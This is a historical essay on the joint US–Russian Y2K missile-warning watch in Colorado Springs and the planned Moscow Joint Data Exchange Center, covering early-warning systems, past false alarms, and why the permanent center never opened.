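# The US–Russian Y2K Center for Strategic Stability as a Precedent for Preventing False Alarms

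## Why the two countries agreed to a joint missile watch

The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, or Y2K center, was a temporary watch room at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Around 1 January 2000, American and Russian officers together monitored US data on missile launches worldwide there, so that neither country would mistake a computer fault for a nuclear attack. The two governments planned a permanent successor in Moscow and agreed on its terms in June 2000, but they never opened it.

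The United States and Russia had reason to watch for missiles together because each country's safety depends on the other's warning equipment as well as its own. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes thousands of the two countries' nuclear weapons standing ready to begin a massive attack within a few minutes, so a false alarm in Moscow could send missiles towards the United States.

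### How early warning works

An early-warning system uses satellites with infrared sensors to detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch. It also uses ground-based radars, which can detect the missile itself only after it has climbed above their horizon.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the two countries' satellites differed. American satellites sit in geostationary orbit, fixed over one point on the equator, and each sweeps a line of about 6,000 detectors across the whole face of the Earth every ten seconds. Russia's Oko satellites flew long elliptical orbits that gave them a slanting view of the American missile fields, so that a rising missile stood out against black space. This reduced false alarms from sunlight on clouds, but the satellites could not detect a missile during roughly the first minute of flight, when it was still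 too low.

*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) sets out the usual rule that a reliable detection needs confirmation from two systems that work on different physical principles. The reason is that an error in one system need not affect the other. Sunlight can cause a false reading in an infrared sensor but not in a radar, and a radar that misreads a research rocket does not change what a satellite records over a missile field.

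Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after detecting an attack but before it lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them in their silos. Leaders have to decide while the incoming missiles are in the air, so procedures have to favor speed, and the leaders have little to go on except the warning system. Podvig points out that a false warning is harder to guard against than an unauthorized launch. Engineers can design safeguards against an unauthorized launch because it would probably not look like a normal sequence of orders, whereas a false warning sets off the same sequence as a real one, with every part of the command system working as intended.

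Podvig compared missile flights from likely launch points with the moments when satellites and radars could detect them, to estimate how much time each country would have. In most of his scenarios, the United States has confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia may detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and may not have confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Geography explains most of the difference. American submarines can fire from close to Russian territory, with a flight time of about 15 minutes or less, while missiles from Russian submarines need about 25. Russian radars are also near the targets they protect, so missiles cross their horizon late. The exact margins are uncertain. Steinbruner puts American radar confirmation at roughly 15 minutes before impact, later than Podvig does, but Russia is at a disadvantage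 in both analyses.

### Three false alarms

Both countries' warning systems had already produced false alarms of an attack. On 9 November 1979, someone at Cheyenne Mountain, the American warning headquarters in Colorado, mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike. Missile crews under the Great Plains prepared to launch. According to Forden and colleagues, American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches.

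In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistakenly reported five incoming American Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether to believe the warning, and he judged it false. The satellite's sensor had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

In the third case, on 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues reconstruct why Russian radars misidentified it as a Trident, the American submarine missile. The rocket's third stage burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up into range, trailing the rest of the rocket at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then resembled a Trident's second stage in speed and height. The rocket was heading away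 from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. An attacker might set off a warhead on that route to blind Russian radars before the main strike.

Accounts disagree about how close Russia came to launching. *The Midnight Crossing* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) reports that President Boris Yeltsin activated his "nuclear briefcase" while officials stood ready to retaliate. But Forden and colleagues write that Moscow has never released official details, and that outsiders don't know what happened in the chain of command beyond Yeltsin's direct part in assessing the alarm and deciding not to retaliate. Some Western analysts saw the episode as a possible failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts replied that it proved the system worked. Russia's satellites probably calmed the situation. The country still had a full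 set in 1995, and they showed no launches from the American missile fields.

According to the magazine, Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles.

### What had gone wrong with Russian warning by 1999

Four years later Russia could no longer count on that kind of reassurance. Most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting at the end of their working lives. Forden and colleagues cite a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that the remaining ones could provide early warning for at most 17 hours a day, "and possibly much less". Only one Russian early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit still worked, and it dated from 1992.

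Radar coverage had gaps as well. The breakup of the Soviet Union had left several radars on foreign soil, and the station at Skrunda in Latvia, which watched for attacks from the Atlantic, shut down on 31 August 1998. No radar covered one corridor from the Pacific. According to an analysis by Forden and colleagues, a Trident missile fired through that corridor could have destroyed Moscow with no warning time.

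They concluded that the danger of war by false alarm might be greater than ever. By 2006 Podvig, one of the three, was less worried. He argued that because so few minutes were available, the Soviet Union had probably planned on an attack coming only in a crisis, after it had raised its forces' readiness. In peacetime Russian forces "cannot and do not rely" on warning data to launch, and their commanders had years to get used to the decline. If he is right, a false alarm on a quiet New Year's night was unlikely to end in a launch. The same alarm would have been more dangerous during a confrontation, and there was one in 1999.

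### What officials feared from the date fault

Many computers of the period stored only the last two digits of the year. When 99 changed to 00, they might read the new year as 1900 and either stop or keep running and produce wrong results.

Officials did not share the popular fear that missiles would launch themselves. AFP's *US, Russian Sign Y2K Safeguard Pact* (1999) noted that Russian procedures required people to turn the launch keys. Edward Warner, the assistant secretary of defense who led the American side in the Y2K talks, told senators in September 1999 that a date failure would more likely lock up the launch system than trigger a launch (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K & Russia*, 2000).

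The concern was about the missile-warning screens. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified in March that Russian screens "could go blank", according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center*. Officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September also thought a Russian satellite could conceivably generate false data, which would be worse than a blank screen. Hamre had made the same point about American computer systems, saying that people can tell something is wrong when a system is dead, but may keep getting bad data from one that seems to work.

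It is hard to tell how much these fears influenced the agreement. In written testimony, Warner called a failure in either country's warning systems "extremely remote" and gave calming the public as one purpose of the center. By late December, The Washington Times (1999) quoted Hamre as not really worried even about false reports. The firmest evidence of a real fault came from technical experts from the two countries, who found date problems that would have kept six of their seven direct lines, the "hotlines" between leaders and ministries, from working fully over the New Year. Without repairs, Moscow might have had confusing data on its warning screens and a poor connection to Washington on the same night.

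### From the summit statement to the signing

The plan for a joint center predated the concern about Y2K. Washington and Moscow had notified each other of some missile launches since 1971, and of all their long-range launches from land and submarines since 1988. At a Moscow summit on 2 September 1998, Clinton and Yeltsin went further, promising in their *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998) to continuously exchange data from their warning systems. The statement mentioned only the "possible establishment" of a jointly operated center, but Yeltsin told the press the same day that there would be one, on Russian territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Summit Brings Two Minor Arms Control Agreements*.

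The two countries were to exchange processed data, meaning launch reports that a national warning center had already filtered and interpreted. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell* (1998), a reporter asked several times whether either side could withhold data on a particular launch. Bell, the president's arms control adviser, would not speculate, and Warner said only that this was "not the general direction". Steinbruner recalls that negotiation before the summit was cursory and left the essential details to be settled later.

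By early 1999 the Pentagon doubted that the permanent exchange would be running by the New Year. So at a meeting in Moscow on 18 and 19 February, Warner's delegation proposed that, as a stopgap, both countries staff a room in Colorado Springs for about a month, using American data. Hamre said the model was the air traffic control center in Cold War Berlin, where Russian, French, British and American controllers had worked together.

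Sources differ on how Russia first responded. Garamone (1999), in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, wrote for the Pentagon's news service that Russia "has agreed". But in extracts from a briefing the day before, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US and Russia Cooperate on 'Millenium Bug' Nuclear Threat* (1999), Warner reported only an unofficial reaction from staff officers, who had asked for clarification and raised the possibility that Russia might also supply its own data.

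Then NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, in the war over Kosovo. Two days later a Russian defense official told Interfax that the ministry was ending its Y2K cooperation with the Pentagon. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Mixed Reports on US-Russia Y2K Cooperation* (1999) records that Russia sent Washington no formal notice, and that as late as 19 April a Pentagon official in Moscow was insisting that nobody had called off the cooperation. But most of the work stopped. The session planned for April did not take place, and in July the Pentagon was still waiting for a reply to its invitations. Only the hotline technicians stayed in touch through the spring. A Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, had warned on 2 March that the risk of a wrong decision rises "when international tensions escalate". By his argument, the two sides broke off their precautions when the tensions had made them more useful.

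The Pentagon kept preparing the Colorado site regardless. Talks resumed in August, after the war ended. In early September the Russian defense minister, Igor Sergeyev, still said that the outcome would depend on his meeting with his American counterpart, William Cohen, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian-U.S. Talks Set on Y2K-Related Early Warning Center*. On 13 September 1999 the two men signed a joint statement in Moscow declaring that they intended to establish the center. They reached no agreement that day on the permanent one.

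The agreement required little of Russia. The United States would pay for the center, which would cost about $8 million according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center*, and Russia would not have to show its own sensor data. American officials had wanted the center's screens to show data from both countries' systems, but the Russians balked at revealing their system's strengths and weaknesses, a US defense official told the Los Angeles Times. Warner told the Senate only that the talks had not gone far enough to persuade them.

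This explanation comes from an American official who asked not to be named. It fits what Forden and colleagues heard from knowledgeable Russians, who suspected that Washington wanted to use the proposed Moscow center to study Russia's weaknesses while doing little to repair them. It fits less well with the staff officers' suggestion in February, or with Steinbruner's later judgment that Russia had less to hide than the United States because the limits of Russia's system were widely known. The war may have hardened the Russian position between February and September, though none of the participants said so on the record.

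Dropping the request meant that data flowed only from the Americans to the Russians. Forden and colleagues had questioned whether Russian leaders would trust such data if they suspected a surprise attack. That doubt mattered less for a computer fault, since an officer whose screen in Russia had gone blank mainly needed data from someone else's working sensors. But if a Russian computer reported missiles that did not exist, the shared displays would not show it, and the Americans at the center would learn of the false alarm only if Moscow told them.

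## Running the joint watch in Colorado Springs

The Y2K center was on the second floor of Building 1840, an office block just inside the gates of Peterson Air Force Base. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1999 that the plan called for clusters of desks with computers and monitors, a large video display, and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia. The main American warning center was 12 miles away, inside Cheyenne Mountain. The Americans did not let the Russian officers into its command center. Lieutenant Colonel Greg Boyette, who had taken part in the negotiations, told the Associated Press that there was still "residual distrust", and that his side "didn't ask them to give away the farm, either".

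The room was planned to cost about $8 million, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* described a "$4.5-million monitoring center" at the New Year. The sources don't break down either figure. The lower one is probably closer to the cost of the finished room, since it dates from after construction ended. The higher one may have been a cautious estimate, or may have included running costs such as the Russians' expenses, which the US military paid.

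### The crew and the data

Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to a Los Angeles Times reporter who visited during the watch. Chen's later essay *Y2K* describes eight-hour shifts running around the clock.

Most sources put the number of Russians at 18. The Associated Press and Scoblic, in *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*, gave that figure in advance, and Steinbruner repeated it afterwards. Eighteen officers make six crews of three, enough for each crew to work one shift every two days. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* gives 19, and Chen gives 20. Some reporters may have included a commander or an interpreter, which would explain the difference, but none of them says so.

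Information about a launch reached Moscow in four steps:

1. American satellites detected the heat of the rocket, and radars then tracked it.
2. The signals went to Cheyenne Mountain, where the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) processed them.
3. The resulting report appeared on the screens in Building 1840. The Russians could read this processed data but could not manipulate it, and they never had access to the raw signals.
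4. The officers of both countries discussed the report, and the Russians passed it on by secure telephone to a command center in Moscow.

Warner told the U.S. Senate that the Americans in the room had their own voice link to NORAD. Only Cheyenne Mountain supplied data to the room electronically. An officer in Moscow had to read out any data from Russian sensors over the telephone, so Lieutenant Colonel David Hale, who commanded the first crew, overstated Moscow's role when he called the room "a fusion center between Moscow and Cheyenne Mountain".

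The two sides had agreed to share seven facts about each launch: the time of liftoff, the launch point, the direction of flight, the time of impact, the place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. They would monitor only launches with a range of 500 kilometers or more, which excluded most battlefield missiles. The Washington Times reported that the officers would also see a "threat fan", the spread of targets a missile might be heading for.

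Kozaryn (1999), in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, reported from Moscow that Defense Secretary Cohen had promised to tell the Russians about alarming events besides missile launches, such as a plane straying across a border because of a computer fault. Warner also expected the Russians to use the telephone line if they wanted advice about a power failure or other Y2K problem that had military consequences.

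The crews also tested a secure website on which each country could post its planned rocket launches in advance. An officer who saw a launch on the display could check the site to see whether someone had announced it. In 1995, Norway had to rely on a letter making its way through a foreign bureaucracy to announce its launch. The site was a prototype. Lieutenant Colonel Jon Wicklund, who wrote the center's operating procedures, compared the trial to releasing the first version of Microsoft Windows and letting users give feedback.

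### A false launch on a Russian screen: an illustration

In this hypothetical case, it is just after midnight in Moscow and 2 p.m. in Colorado when a date fault makes the computer at a Russian radar station falsely report a missile from an American submarine in the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues estimate that a real missile could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected it. The Los Angeles Times gives 6 to 10 minutes for a decision to retaliate. This case assumes that Moscow has eight minutes to decide.

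If Russia's warning system gives a false alarm, the display in Colorado Springs shows no launch because the American sensors have detected none. The officers there have no reason to call Moscow, so a duty officer in Moscow has to call the Russian officers at the center and ask what the American sensors have detected.

The Russians look at the display and find no launch. One of the Americans calls NORAD to ask whether the satellites covering that part of the ocean are working, and whether they picked up anything too faint to report. NORAD answers that the satellites are working and have detected nothing. The Russians have to trust this answer, because an empty display looks the same to them whether the satellites detected nothing, the software discarded a weak signal, or someone at Cheyenne Mountain withheld a report.

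A Russian officer then tells Moscow that the American display shows no launch. The sources give no timings, but if the calls have taken three minutes, Moscow has five minutes left to decide whether to believe its own radar or the American display. Russia cannot check with its satellites, because the working ones watch the American missile fields and not the open Atlantic.

A false report of land-based missiles would leave the Russians more time, and their radars would detect nothing when the missiles should have come over the horizon. American data would therefore add most during a false report of submarine-launched missiles, when the Russians had no second sensor, but they would also have the least time to ask for the data.

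Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb* said that if Russian screens went dark or wrongly showed an American launch, the Russian team would tell Moscow over the hotline that it was a false alarm. This simpler account leaves out the first call, from Moscow to its team. "We didn't expect them to call us saying, 'My screen just went blank,'" Hamre said of the Russians in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 4 January. That was why the Pentagon had put Russian officers at American terminals with their own line to Moscow. Moscow could ask its officers what the American screens showed without formally admitting a fault to Washington, although the American officers and translators were in the same room.

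### A quiet New Year

The Russians arrived on 21 December 1999, according to Steinbruner, and the round-the-clock watch ran for 17 days, from 30 December to 15 January 2000. Steinbruner's end date of 16 January probably includes the Russians' last day at the base. In February 1999, Warner had hoped to start at the beginning of December.

The first launches came before midnight on 31 December. Russian troops fired three short-range Scud missiles at Chechnya, the breakaway republic where Russia was fighting a war, and American warning satellites detected them. The United States had upgraded those satellites since the Gulf War to catch such small missiles, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999). Officials in Washington quickly said the firing had nothing to do with Y2K. The launches did not count as an incident under the center's rules because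 the Scuds fell well below the 500-kilometer limit. An unnamed American defense official said detecting Scuds fired into Chechnya had become routine. The detections showed that the American sensors were working, but gave the two crews no conflicting data to resolve.

When midnight came in Moscow, people in the room applauded. Colonel Sergey Kaplin, the Russian commander, said, "You can see the lights are on in Moscow," according to a Chicago Tribune report that Chen quotes. An American sergeant toasted the Russian next to him with mineral water. The day's main surprise for both countries' officers was Yeltsin's resignation. A reporter later asked Hamre whether the Russians had needed to phone home about anything else, and he said no.

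Peter Verga, the Pentagon official in charge of the work with Russia, reported at noon on 1 January that the center had handled no incidents that met its criteria and that the repaired hotlines had worked normally (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). Hamre added that the American early-warning satellites had operated without disruption.

Another American satellite system had failed, however. At 7 p.m. in Washington (midnight Greenwich Mean Time), a computer stopped working at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. Myers (2000), in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails*, reported that the satellite kept running but the station could not process what it sent. Hamre first said the outage had lasted two to three hours. Three days later he said the backup procedures were working by 11:45 p.m., nearly five hours after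 the failure Myers describes. Full service returned on the evening of 2 January.

How much intelligence the Pentagon lost is still unclear. Hamre said that some was "lost forever", but that the backup had immediately restored more than half of the normal flow. When the Chicago Tribune reported a much larger loss, the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, told reporters that "the story was wrong", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January. The cause is better established. Bacon explained in the Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* that engineers had tested each part of the repair separately but never all together, and that the parts did not fit.

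The system was used for reconnaissance, not missile warning, so its failure did not affect the displays in Building 1840. The failure does show that a serious date fault could survive a $3.6 billion repair program. The other failures in the American military were minor, such as those of a cash register in Okinawa and an entry-card reader at a communications site.

Hamre said that he did not know whether Russia's warning system had suffered any Y2K failures, and agreed that the Americans would learn of one only if the Russians told them. He thought they probably wouldn't, and his own conduct supported that view. He had known about the satellite fault on New Year's Eve but kept it from the press until the next day, and he told reporters that he would not have revealed it before he had a fix. So all anyone can say about Russia is that no false alarm was reported.

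### Would Moscow have believed American data?

Before the center opened, Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst and former American missile launch officer, called it "just a Band-Aid" in The Washington Times. He complained that it drew attention away from Russia's weakening control over its nuclear forces. In setting out his doubts, the newspaper noted that the Russians would see only processed signals, and asked whether they would believe their own data or assurances from an American air base if their own system reported an attack.

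Forden had already raised this doubt with Podvig and Postol, and he pressed it further in 2001. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, he called the planned center in Moscow "inherently ineffective because the Russians may not believe U.S. early-warning data". At a Cato seminar that year, Fox News reported, he said Moscow would not rely on U.S. information in times of tension. The reasoning applies more strongly to the Y2K center, where all the data was American. A country planning a surprise attack would have every reason to send its victim an empty display. The Russians could not rule that out, because they had no raw data to check and the Americans could cut off the feed whenever they liked.

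Past false alarms support Forden's argument. He counted at least four in the preceding 20 years, and in three of them leaders were reassured by their own country's satellites when other systems indicated an attack. Forden therefore wanted Washington to spend its money on repairing Russia's satellites. Steinbruner agreed that filtered data might cause suspicion in a crisis, but he concluded that the two countries should share the sensor output itself, along with the methods for interpreting it.

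Hamre came closest to answering the critics at the 4 January briefing, when a reporter asked whether Russia might react to a false alarm. He said neither country relies on its warning screens alone. If a Russian screen went blank, he said, officers would also know that the Americans had not dispersed their bombers or sent out their submarines in the past week, and that the president was at a public ceremony rather than in a bunker.

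Hamre's argument works well for a blank screen when tensions are low. Blank screens worried even some people who otherwise thought the Y2K danger exaggerated. One of them, Peter Pry, a congressional staff member and former CIA analyst, imagined Russian generals wondering whether a radar blackout was the first wave of an attack. In that situation, the American display would at least not contradict anything the Russians had in front of them. But Hamre dismissed as "implausible" the harder case of a screen showing missiles that were not there, although a Soviet satellite had reported five such missiles in 1983. His argument is also weaker in a confrontation, when the bombers might well have dispersed and the president might be in a bunker. Those signs would make a false alarm more believable just when Moscow had most reason to distrust American data.

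The 17 days in Colorado cannot settle this dispute, because the crews never had to resolve a false alarm. The absence of false alarms is also not evidence that the center prevented a mistaken launch. At a rate of four false alarms in 20 years, the chance of one in any given 17 days is about 1 in 100. The date fault may have raised the odds, but an uneventful watch was likely whether or not Russians took part.

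The watch did show that the two militaries could staff such a room together. Officers who had spent their careers preparing to fight each other shared shifts around the clock, with working telephone lines and procedures that both sides accepted, and Steinbruner heard that both found the experience "very congenial". A NORAD spokesman said that the training and experience had laid the groundwork for the permanent center, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). But the Americans had hosted the watch, paid for it and supplied all the data. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Russia had backed away from an earlier proposal to place American officers in Moscow as well, and that the Russian Defense Ministry did not intend to invite any to its missile control centers on New Year's Eve. A permanent center in Moscow would require Russia to host American officers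 and share its own warning data.

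## The permanent center in Moscow that never opened

On 4 June 2000 in Moscow, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), under which Russia would host American officers and share its own warning data. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) described the center as the first permanent joint operation involving the two countries' military personnel.

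The presidents had failed to agree on a larger issue, amending the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States wanted the change so that it could build a national missile defense, but Russian military planners would not accept the American terms. Steinbruner thinks the two leaders turned to the center to work around that impasse.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000) called for each country to appoint a head of the center, and the two heads would have equal rights in running it. Two officers from each country would staff every shift. Russia would also supply the guards, cooks and cleaners, which is why the staff list has 81 Russians and 16 Americans. Nextgov put the cost at $7 million and the completion date at June 2001.

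Unlike in Colorado, each country would send the Moscow center processed data from its own satellites and radars. A Pentagon official told Nextgov that officers would compare a Russian display with an American one. If a Russian computer falsely reported missiles and Russia passed the report on, officers from both countries would see launches on the Russian display and none on the American one.

Combining US and Russian data could also have improved detection of launches by other countries. Bruce Blair, who called the Y2K center a Band-Aid, oversaw simulations of such launches with Russian scientists in the 1990s. He told The Christian Science Monitor in 2004 that the two countries' systems performed 20 to 70 percent better together (*US and Russia nukes*).

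The reports would arrive in "near real time, if possible", and would not identify the sensor they came from, so a Russian officer could not have told whether an American report came from a satellite or a radar, or whether both had confirmed it. The agreement also left it to a Joint Commission of defense officials to decide later what the officers should do when their screens showed conflicting information.

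Coverage would widen in three phases, and the commission had to approve each step:

1. Phase I covered the two countries' ICBMs and SLBMs and, with rare exceptions, their space launches.
2. Phase II added their other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 kilometers or a peak altitude above 500.
3. Phase III added other countries' missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometers, if they were heading over or towards American or Russian territory. It also added some foreign space launches, and any foreign launch that one side thought the other might misread.

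Phase I was narrower than the worldwide watch in Colorado. It would also have left out the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which was neither a weapon nor an orbital launcher.

A second agreement, a memorandum on launch notifications, dealt with launches of that kind. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed it on 16 December 2000. According to a Pentagon official interviewed for *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001), the 1995 incident was one of the main reasons for it. The memorandum covered ballistic launches with a range or altitude above 500 kilometers, though either country could exempt launches in combat. Notice was due at least 24 hours before the launch window opened, and confirmation within 48 hours of the launch (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Miscalculation*).

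The Russian Foreign Ministry's summary, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), describes a system with room for 200 users, so that other countries could join. But the two governments planned to run this fairly simple exchange of messages from the Moscow center, whose building did not yet exist.

The June agreement would last ten years, with five-year extensions if both sides wanted them, and the two countries would split the costs equally. Article 9 postponed decisions on Russian taxes and customs duties until the two sides had settled the center's design. Article 15 left liability for damage to later agreements and barred construction until those agreements were in force.

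### How precise the reports would be

The reports would have contained the same seven facts that the officers shared in Colorado. The agreement fixed a format for most of them:

| Fact shared in Colorado | Format agreed for Moscow |
|---|---|
| Time of liftoff | Hour and minute |
| Launch point | Latitude and longitude to one minute of arc, or under 2 km |
| Type of booster | Broad class, such as ICBM or space launcher |
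| Direction of flight | Azimuth (compass direction of launch) to one degree |
| Place of impact | Left to the Joint Commission |
| Time of impact | Hour and minute, if known |
| One missile or several | "Single" or "multiple" |

Two flight paths that leave the same point one degree of azimuth apart are about 110 km apart after 9,000 km, roughly the distance from the missile fields of Wyoming to Moscow. This assumes a spherical Earth of radius R = 6,371 km, on which the gap after a distance d is R × sin(d/R) × π/180. A band 110 km wide could contain both a city and a missile base. The field for place of impact might have narrowed down the location, but the two sides had not agreed how exact that field would be.

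This lack of precision was one reason Steinbruner warned in 2001 about suspicion in a crisis. He also noted that the reports would give no margins of error, so officers would struggle to compare them with their own country's readings. Suppose that during a confrontation a Russian radar tracks a missile, and its operators calculate a launch direction of 12.4 degrees while the American report gives 13. At 9,000 km, the difference comes to about 65 km. Rounding or an error in either measurement could explain it, but the Russians might also suspect a second missile or an altered report. And if the American report said "multiple", it could mean two missiles or two hundred.

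He feared that the center would seem to work in quiet years and then fail under pressure, "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen". He admitted that nobody could measure the point at which limited data starts to do more harm than good.

The Americans wanted to start with limited detail because more exact reports would have revealed how well their sensors worked, and because Russia would already be getting essentially what the United States gave its allies. They planned to add detail in stages, moving to the next after each one succeeded. By Steinbruner's account, the Russians leaned towards getting full detail early for a limited area, such as Iran, and bringing in more countries. He conceded that this would have raised the secrecy problem sooner, since American sensors work in much the same way everywhere.

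The criticism is strongest when there is a real launch to interpret, as in 1995. If a computer falsely reports an attack, Moscow needs the Americans to confirm that they have detected nothing, and a one-degree difference in azimuth is irrelevant. Forden's objection is that Moscow might not believe them, which more precise data would not have resolved.

### Taxes, liability and missile defense

In the spring of 2001, weeks before the center was due to open, the two governments were still arguing over taxes on its renovation. Bleek's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* reports that Russia wanted American contractors to pay import duties and taxes, and refused to exempt them from liability. On 10 May, a fire gutted a control center near Serpukhov and cut Moscow's contact with four early-warning satellites. American data would have been useful to Moscow during the outage, which lasted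 one day according to some Russian reports and four days according to others.

Fox News reported that the sums at stake were small, but American officials did not want to set a precedent that would cause trouble elsewhere. The United States had spent roughly $7 billion in a decade on securing nuclear weapons and material, so a concession over one $7 million center could have been expensive if it had to be repeated in other programs. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said in 2001 that the center could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled the matter within two months, but he was still negotiating over the center in 2008.

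The change of president also delayed the project. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 more committed to missile defense and generally suspicious of Clinton's agreements, Steinbruner writes, and put the center under review. When Bush and Putin first met that June, the former kindergarten that Russia had provided for the center was abandoned and its lot overgrown, and local teenagers reportedly drank there. The Clinton Presidential Library's guide to its own records nonetheless describes the center as operating in Moscow with staff on duty 24 hours a day.

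The delay also held up other notifications. In 2002 the United States joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code under which countries announce their missile and space launches. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, the United States said it would start sending those announcements once the Moscow system was working. Russia began sending its own in 2004 and stopped in January 2008, partly because other members were not sending theirs. Alberque and colleagues date the first American announcements to June 2010.

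By then a legal settlement was within reach. In the autumn of 2006 the two governments resolved the same tax and liability questions for a more contentious project, plutonium disposal, and American officials hoped to copy the solution. But in April 2007, in *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, two Russian officials told Arms Control Today that the center now depended on what Washington did about its plan to base ten missile interceptors in Poland. Moscow did not want to risk revealing technical details of its warning system to a country that was deploying interceptors. The Americans were surprised and said Russia had never told them of any such link.

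Talks continued anyway. *JDEC Invitation Delivered to Russian Foreign Ministry* (U.S. Embassy in Moscow, 2007) records that in mid-June 2007 Russia had not yet formed a position for discussions in Washington. But the two sides met at the end of that month. By early 2008 Russia had released the site for another use and named two alternative sites.

A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), shows how narrow the dispute had become. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian lawyers, asked what damage the Americans had in mind. Their examples were a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the parking lot, and a design fault that made a terrorist attack worse for the neighbors.

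By the end of the day, the Russians had provisionally accepted that neither government would sue the other. They would not extend this protection to American contractors, because Bavykin's ministry could not justify immunity for private firms to the Duma, the Russian parliament. A colonel from the defense ministry also wanted to exclude contractors from the tax provisions, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the United States might then pay more than its half of the costs. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia JDEC Experts Meetings (Site Security and Legal Issues)* (2008), Washington proposed more talks for August, including a session on security for the building, which had not yet been selected.

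### Legal detail or lack of political will

Vladimir Dvorkin, the Russian general who had warned in 1999 about decisions made under tension, blamed the center's failure to open on "a lack of political will on both sides" in a 2004 interview with The Christian Science Monitor. Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that liability and taxes might matter to a State Department lawyer but were "minuscule" next to human survival.

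The legal obstacle was real, since Article 15 ruled out construction without a liability deal, and Russia was still refusing to exempt American contractors seven years after Bleek first reported it. But the two governments probably did not need eight years to settle liability, since they had already solved the same problem for plutonium. They had also opened the Colorado center less than four months after agreeing to it, when they faced a deadline that neither could move. That center was easier to set up because the Americans were working on their own base and paying for everything, but how quickly it opened suggests that urgency mattered more than legal difficulty.

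Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, attributes the failure first to tax and liability issues and later to Russian concerns about missile defense. That sequence fits the evidence best. The legal negotiations lasted through the years when Moscow still wanted the center, and by the time the lawyers were close to a settlement, Moscow had a reason to hold back. If the negotiators had settled liability before the 2000 summit, the center might well have opened.

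The permanent center might not have survived even if it had opened. NATO and Russia set up a similar exchange for air traffic, with coordination centers in Warsaw and Moscow, and declared it operational in 2011. They abandoned it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, as Alberque and colleagues recount.

### Attempts to revive it

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev took up the idea again on 6 July 2009. They said in the White House's *Joint Statement by Dmitry A. Medvedev, President of the Russian Federation* (2009) that their experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the center, which would become the basis for a notification system open to many countries. On 24 June 2010 they promised further meetings on exchanging launch data.

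The agreement's ten-year term ended on 4 June 2010, three weeks before that second promise. It probably lapsed then, since an extension required both governments to agree and Collina, writing in July, doesn't mention one. But he doesn't mention an expiry either, so the lapse is unconfirmed. A lapse would have made little practical difference, because there was no center to close. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides gave up after Russia violated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

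The center's purpose had also shifted. Collina notes that officials who had first promoted it to support Russia's weak warning system now saw it as a step towards cooperation on missile defense. American and Russian experts took the same approach in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021). They recommended a center based on the JDEC, with the same procedures, joint staffing and location, "as soon as political conditions permit". It would mainly help both countries defend against other countries' medium- and intermediate-range missiles. This purpose gave the two militaries a stronger reason to share exact data, but tied the center to missile defense, which had divided them since 2000. As of May 2026, Alberque and colleagues were still describing the JDEC as a failed effort.

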